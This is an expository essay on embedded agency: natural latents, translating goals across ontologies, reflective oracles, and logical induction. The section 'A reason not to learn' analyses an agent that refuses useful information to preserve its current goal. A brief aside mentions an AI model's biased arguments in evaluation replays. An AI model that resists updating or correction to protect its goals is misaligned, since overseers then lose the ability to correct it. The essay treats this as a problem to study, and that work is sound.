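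Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out which concepts are certain to carry over. A latent, in their sense, is a hidden variable in a model, such as the bias of a coin. A latent is natural with respect to two parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the agent knows the latent, observing one part tells it nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: the agent can work out the latent from either part alone.

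Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and the latent is which kind of coin it is. The agent can determine the latent from any single toss, and after that it can learn nothing new about the other tosses from any one of them. Temperature is approximately natural in a gas that has reached equilibrium. Any sizable portion of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the agent knows the temperature, it can learn almost nothing about one portion from the details of another some distance away.

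Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, but their theorem also applies to one agent before and after it replaces its model. If both models make the same predictions about the two parts, and the new model's latents satisfy mediation, the agent can calculate any natural latent of the old model from the latents of the new one. This works because the new latents account for everything the two parts have in common, which includes any old latent that the agent can calculate from either part alone.

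An old latent that satisfies mediation but not redundancy provably has no such guarantee. The new model might use either the first or the second part of the world as its latent, so the guarantee requires that the agent can work out the old latent from each part alone.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses were heads, and does the same with another 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. "Mostly heads" nearly satisfies redundancy, since the two batches usually agree. After Carol sees one batch, her uncertainty about whether the other is mostly heads averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit before any tosses. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

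The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about "mostly heads". An agent with a goal about which side the coin favors could therefore adopt a model with an exact bias and almost always know what its goal meant. "Mostly heads" doesn't satisfy mediation, because even if we know the coin lands mostly heads, a batch with 900 heads suggests that the next will have about 900 too. But a goal needs to satisfy only redundancy, as long as the new model's latents satisfy mediation.

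As the coin example shows, small errors in the two conditions cause only small errors in the translation. The bound on the error grows with the number of observations that the agent treats as separate parts, so comparing two large batches of tosses gives a tighter bound than comparing a thousand single tosses. But many things are not redundant. If the only evidence of a diamond is inside a locked box, nothing outside the box determines whether the diamond is there, and the theorem doesn't apply. Even when the theorem does apply, it proves only that a translation exists, and the agent still has to find it.

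The assumption that both models make the same predictions is harder to satisfy. *natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* gives a counterexample in which the predictions are almost the same but the natural latents don't carry nearly the same information. This is a serious limitation because an agent usually replaces a model when it predicts badly. However, the two models only need to make the same predictions about the parts of the world that define the goal, so a goal is safest if it concerns something the old model already predicted well.

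A separate paper, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, claimed that if there is a natural latent that the observations determine only with some probability, there is also one that they determine fully. Harwood and Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, found a fatal flaw in the proof. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, acknowledged the mistake and proved a related result with a different measure of error. The proof of the translation theorem does not use the flawed step.

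### When the old goal has no counterpart

Sometimes nothing in the new model corresponds to what the agent wanted. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes hypothetical people who value warmth for its own sake. They come to believe that heat is a fluid called caloric and conclude that they value caloric. Then they learn that caloric doesn't exist and that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could give up the goal, or look for the thing most like caloric, perhaps electricity. They could also go back to valuing warmth, as they did before they had the theory, and find that warm things still exist.

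Going back seems the most sensible, but logic doesn't require it. An agent could consistently stop caring about warmth or value the motion of particles instead. Arbital therefore appeals to the feelings about warmth that people still have while deciding. An artificial agent may have no such feelings, so it would need a record of why it had the goal. If the robot stored "stand in the third cell, because the charger is there", it could look for the charger.

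Extending an old goal can also mean making a new value judgment. When a diamond maker learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Biologists can describe a chimpanzee's brain in detail, but people still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee. In Colthurst's example, designers make a robot risk-averse about one resource, so it prefers a certain gain to an even chance of twice as much. If the robot discovers a second resource, its old goal doesn't determine how risk-averse it should be about that one.

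The agent could ask its programmers. Arbital describes this as better than acting on an average of the possible meanings, especially when they call for different plans. But the agent also has to find its programmers in the new model. If it knows them only as objects made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has the same problem identifying them.

A reader commenting on the article argues that this difficulty comes from writing the agent's concepts by hand. An agent that learned what a programmer is from its observations can learn it again under a new theory of physics. This seems right for finding a programmer, who will look and sound the same as before. It doesn't settle cases like carbon-14, where the agent can identify everything involved and still not know what its programmers would want. The robot can ask about its third cell without mentioning cells: "Should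 I stop two moves from the left end, or one move from the right?"

### A reason not to learn

An agent that expects to lose its goal when it changes its model may prefer to keep the old model. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on how agents update causal models, values an action by its immediate payoff plus the value of what the agent learns from it. The paper assumes that the agent will make the best use of this information later, and considers it perhaps reasonable to assume that the agent can always determine its own utility. In an ontological crisis the agent can't determine its utility, so information that would otherwise be useful can look harmful.

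Suppose the robot has to make a delivery and can first test its map without using any time or resources. It believes the map has a 0.8 probability of being right. It always succeeds with a correct map and succeeds half the time with a wrong one, so its chance of success without the test is 0.9. If the robot can correct its map and keep its goal, the test raises this chance to 1. If a new map would void the goal, the robot expects to succeed only when the old map is right, so the test lowers its chance to 0.8, and the robot should refuse it if it judges by its current goal.

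An agent might also seek out particular discoveries, such as those that would let it count more things as diamonds. Arbital describes a proof that an agent has no motive to influence how its goal gets identified as desirable. One idea is for the agent to treat the boundaries of its concepts as a historical fact that its later actions can't change.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes agents that are indifferent to changes in their goals. Such an agent pursues one goal before the change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by preventing the change or bringing it about. This works only for changes that the agent's designers programmed it to accept, which is a problem if nobody foresaw the new ontology. In the delivery example, indifference would leave the robot's estimate at 0.9 whether it ran the test or not. The robot would no longer avoid the test, but would skip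 it if running it meant losing any value. If the robot instead had a translation that it expected to preserve its goal, it would run the test as long as doing so lost less than a tenth of the value of a delivery.

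## Can an agent describe its own beliefs, and revise the rules by which it revises?

An agent that replaces its model has to keep track of what it used to believe and why. It stores this record in something physical, such as a memory chip, so a complete model of the world would have to include the agent's own beliefs. The agent has no room for an exact copy of them. It also can't predict its own decisions by simulating itself in full, because the simulated agent would start its own simulation, and so on without end.

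*Embedded Agency* contrasts this situation with playing a video game. The player is outside the game, can hold all of it in mind, and can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging. The robot is made of the same kinds of parts as the rest of the building, and those parts can break or change.

The robot can store a complete copy of its program, since the program stays the same while the robot works. But the robot can know the program's text without knowing what the program will do.

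### A log of past beliefs

A self-description can leave out nearly everything and still be useful. Suppose the robot logs the probability it gave each belief and whether the belief later proved true. It gave 200 beliefs a probability of 0.9, and 150 of them proved true. If that probability had been accurate, about 180 would have proved true, and the chance of 150 or fewer would have been less than one in 100 million, assuming the beliefs were independent.

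The robot should therefore give new beliefs of the same kind a probability of about 0.75. A plan that depends on five such beliefs then has a 24% chance of working, compared with 59% if each belief had a probability of 0.9.

If the beliefs are not independent, the 50 errors could all come from one mistake. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme example, with groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more claims. The claims in each group are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to calculate. A good reasoner gives each claim a probability of 50%. When a group of a billion claims turns out to be true, the reasoner's record looks terrible, although no better guess was available. The robot should therefore count separate causes of error as well as the errors themselves.

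Dividing the log by source is also useful. Suppose 60 of the 100 beliefs from the floor plan were true, and 90 of the 100 from the sensor. The robot should then trust the floor plan much less and the sensor as much as before. The overall figure of 0.75 would be too high for the floor plan and too low for the sensor.

### A map that the builders read

Some facts about an agent change when the agent forms a belief about them. In their MIRI essay, Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong. If the map shows the road passing to the left of a hill, they build it on the right. The mapmaker can know everything about the builders and still not be able to draw an accurate map. (If the builders followed the map instead, every map would be accurate, and the mapmaker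 would have no reason to prefer one.)

An agent has the same problem if it reads a prediction of its own choice before choosing. Giving a probability doesn't always help. If the builders go right whenever the map gives "left" a probability of at least one half, and go left otherwise, any probability the mapmaker writes down will be inaccurate.

A reflective oracle avoids paradoxes of self-reference by randomizing. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" The program may consult the oracle too. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than *p* and "no" if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

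*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) tests this on a program that behaves like the builders. The program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no".

| Oracle's chance of answering "yes" | Program's chance of outputting 1 | Answer the oracle should have given |
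|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | "No" |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | "No" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either, at random |
| 0 | 1 | "Yes" |

Only the third row is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this question as if by tossing a coin. This randomizing makes the oracle less informative. Leike and colleagues prove that nobody could use it to determine which programs eventually stop, a problem that no ordinary program can solve in general.

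### Agents that predict one another

When agents learn about each other, each helps shape the world it is trying to model. Each agent's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, whose strategies depend on their beliefs about it. This makes it hard for an agent's prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning a nonzero probability for what the other agents actually do.

Leike and colleagues give an example with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. In any one round, each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of cooperating until a certain round or until the other player defects, then defecting forever. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is another of the same type, so both players' priors contain a grain of truth.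 But if the players also consider "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may be a strategy that neither considered. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains its own best replies.

Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem with the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with the help of a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a program can choose its best action. Suppose action A is worth 0.8 and action B is worth 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.6. It asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half, and takes action A if the answer is yes. If the two actions are worth the same,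 the probability is exactly one half, so the oracle may answer at random and the agent then acts at random. Since the agent needs only a program and the oracle to choose this way, its best reply is always in the set.

Using this set, Leike and colleagues proved that agents can learn to play well against one another in an environment they don't know at first. Eventually, each agent's strategy is almost always close to the best reply to the others. The agents have to use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it for a while. An agent that always takes the action it considers best may never learn, because it avoids actions it wrongly believes are disastrous.

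No one can program a reflective oracle exactly, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the oracle's behavior, though it never indicates how close the current guess is. Leike and colleagues showed this for programs with two possible outputs, and Wyeth and colleagues extended it to any finite number. Wyeth and colleagues also proved that when players repeat a known game forever, ordinary Bayesian players come close to an equilibrium without Thompson sampling, a result they believe the 2016 paper had not fully proved.

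Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy. The agent predicts its later actions as it would predict anything else, rather than planning them all, and chooses the best next action given those predictions. With a reflective oracle, the agent's actual strategy is among those it considers.

Both papers assume that the environment is computable, possibly with the oracle's help, and that all the agents share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle for separate players, but they think it is sensible for a single agent that models itself and its surroundings. According to the MIRI essay, agents based on reflective oracles also need unlimited processing power, so they know every consequence of their beliefs, which no robot does.

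Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles for agents whose hypotheses describe entire universes, including the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so what it learns about itself can be evidence about other agents. If the robot discovers that only 75% of the beliefs to which it assigns probability 0.9 are true, it has reason to discount reports from other robots running the same program. More controversially, they argue that such an agent can rationally cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will choose. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to defect, since neither player's choice affects the other's.

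### From physics to readings

An agent that describes itself in physical terms also has to connect that description to what it observes. The robot's model of its own electronics may predict that pin 7 on a circuit board will be at 5 volts, but the robot observes only the reading "right end". Demski and Garrabrant suggest in the MIRI essay that an agent might keep a separate "bridging hypothesis", which links what it knows by introspection to its hypotheses about the universe. For the robot, this could be "I get the reading 'right end' when pin 7 is at 5 volts". Without a bridge, a purely physical hypothesis doesn't assign probabilities to readings, so no reading can count for or against it.

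AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, doesn't need a bridge because its hypotheses predict its observations directly. But its model of the world contains a placeholder for the agent instead of a physical object that does the thinking. The robot, by contrast, can use its bridge to predict that there will be no more readings if a falling shelf crushes the circuit board.

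When the robot adopts a new physics, it also needs a new bridge. Suppose its next model contains only electrons and fields. The phrase "pin 7 is at 5 volts" no longer occurs in the model, so the robot has to work out which arrangements of electrons produce the reading "right end". This resembles the problem of translating its goal, but the robot has to solve it first, because it can't test the new physics without a bridge. De Blanc's method for translating goals avoids this problem because each of his models already specifies the sensor readings it predicts.

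A bridge can be wrong even if the physics is right. If a technician has swapped the cables of the two end sensors, the robot will read "left end" at the right end of the corridor, and it might conclude that it has turned around. It can test the bridge by pressing one of the sensors and seeing which reading appears. Demski and Garrabrant are not sure that a separate bridge is the right structure, and they remark that babies don't seem to learn this way.

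### What if the rule for finding mistakes is mistaken?

EvoBelief could revise its rules about plants, but its designers had to correct its standard for what counts as a counterexample. If a designer adds a second set of rules to check the rules for revision, that set may be faulty too, and so may a third set that checks the second.

Suppose the robot follows the faulty rule "If a reading contradicts the map, conclude that a move failed." The designer could respond to the regress in at least three ways.

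**A fixed core.** The designer can stop the regress with a core of rules that the agent never revises, like the unchangeable beliefs of Lorini and Schwarzentruber's agents. This protects those rules from faulty readings and clever arguments. But if the robot's faulty rule is in the core, the robot will always blame its moves. Someone else has to discover the fault, for example by walking down the corridor and counting the cells.

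If the faulty rule is outside the core, the core can contain a way to check it, such as "Test every excuse in a place where you can see whether it is true." The robot would then test its moves near the left end, find no failures, and drop the faulty rule. This works only if the designer chose the right core, which the robot can't check.

**Neurath's boat.** The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can never take it into dry dock, but they can replace any plank while standing on the others. Similarly, an agent can eventually revise any of its rules, and it can use the others to justify each change instead of starting from nothing.

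The robot can examine its faulty rule in this way while relying on its sensor, its arithmetic and its log. The test near the left end would again count against the rule. But suppose the robot had logged "move failed" instead of the reading "neither" on each of its ten crossings. The log now contains ten failures that seem to confirm the rule, although the rule produced them. If the robot replaces only the rule, the logged failures conflict with the new one. If it corrects only the log, the old rule puts the failures back. It would have to change both at once, which Neurath's sailors try to avoid.

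To discover the fault, the robot needs records that don't depend on the rule, such as its raw readings or another robot's log. It can also count its excuses. If they all favor the same conclusion, as Claude Mythos 5's bad arguments did in the AISI replays, the robot has reason to suspect the rule behind them, even if it can't yet find a flaw in any single excuse.

**Logical induction.** The third approach is to let many small reasoners compete and give more influence to those that succeed. Garrabrant and colleagues developed the best-known such theory for claims that an agent could settle by calculation, such as what a long program will output. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about these claims. An ideal reasoner must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2, because both follow from the same axioms. But an agent can know its revision rule exactly without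 having worked out how well the rule will perform.

### How the market works

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 0.7. The traders are programs that look at the prices and decide what to buy or sell. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly settles one claim after another. On day *n*, the algorithm does three things:

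1. It adds the next trader on an endless list. The trader in position *k* starts with a weight of 1/2^*k*.
2. It scales down each trader's trades so that the trader can't lose more than its budget and past winnings.
3. It sets prices at which all the traders together can gain at most 1/2^*n* dollars that day, whichever claims turn out to be true.

The traders' combined gains therefore stay below $1 forever. If any one trader could make unlimited profits at limited risk, the combined gains would also be unlimited, so no trader on the list can. The list contains every trader that runs efficiently, which roughly means that its computing time doesn't grow too fast from day to day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that the exact meaning of "efficient" is not crucial.

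A trader can make money without knowing which claims are true. If a claim costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting $1. Each trader can therefore specialize in exploiting one kind of pricing mistake.

Suppose a faulty rule leads the market to give a probability of 0.9 to each claim in a long series, but only three quarters of the claims are true. A trader that sells one share in each of 200 such claims receives $180 and pays out $150. It can use the $30 profit to sell more shares, which pushes the price toward 75 cents. The faulty rule loses its influence without any part of the system identifying it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no efficient method can find a lasting bias in the prices, provided that the proportion of true claims in the series approaches a fixed value. This condition excludes the series with ever larger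 groups of claims.

The market can also price claims about itself. One example is "On day *n*, the price of this claim will be below 80 cents." Traders should buy if the price is below 80 cents, because the claim is then true, and sell otherwise, because it is false. Over a series of such claims, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will be on. The price can settle because traders have to change their orders gradually as it changes. If they could switch from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, there would be no stable price.

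An agent that rewrites its own rules also needs some reason to trust the agent it will become. In 1934, Gödel, Kleene and Rosser showed that strong forms of self-trust are impossible for a system of formal proof. The market achieves a weaker form. Roughly, its current probability for a claim, conditional on its later probability for that claim being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95. The exceptions are some paradoxical claims, for which a high later probability can be evidence that the claim is false.

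### What the market cannot revise

The traders gain and lose influence, but the budgets, the method for setting prices and the theorem prover stay the same. So logical induction also has a fixed core, though a small one with useful properties that Garrabrant and colleagues have proved. If a bug made the theorem prover mark some false claims as true, traders that predicted these errors would gain influence, and the prices would come to reflect the errors. Someone would have to compare the prover's results with those of an independent prover to discover the bug.

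A robot that applied this idea to its readings would likewise depend on its log. If the log recorded that moves had failed, traders that bet on those failures would win.

The market can also be extremely slow. The trader that would expose a particular fault might be 100th on the list, with a starting weight of less than one in 10^30. Nobody can calculate in general how long the market will take to give a provable claim a high price. If someone could, a program could decide whether any claim is provable by running the market for that long and checking the price, and no program can decide that for every claim. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend their algorithm for practical use. A designer who needs a robot to find a faulty rule by next week still has to guess where the fault might be and give the robot a test for it.
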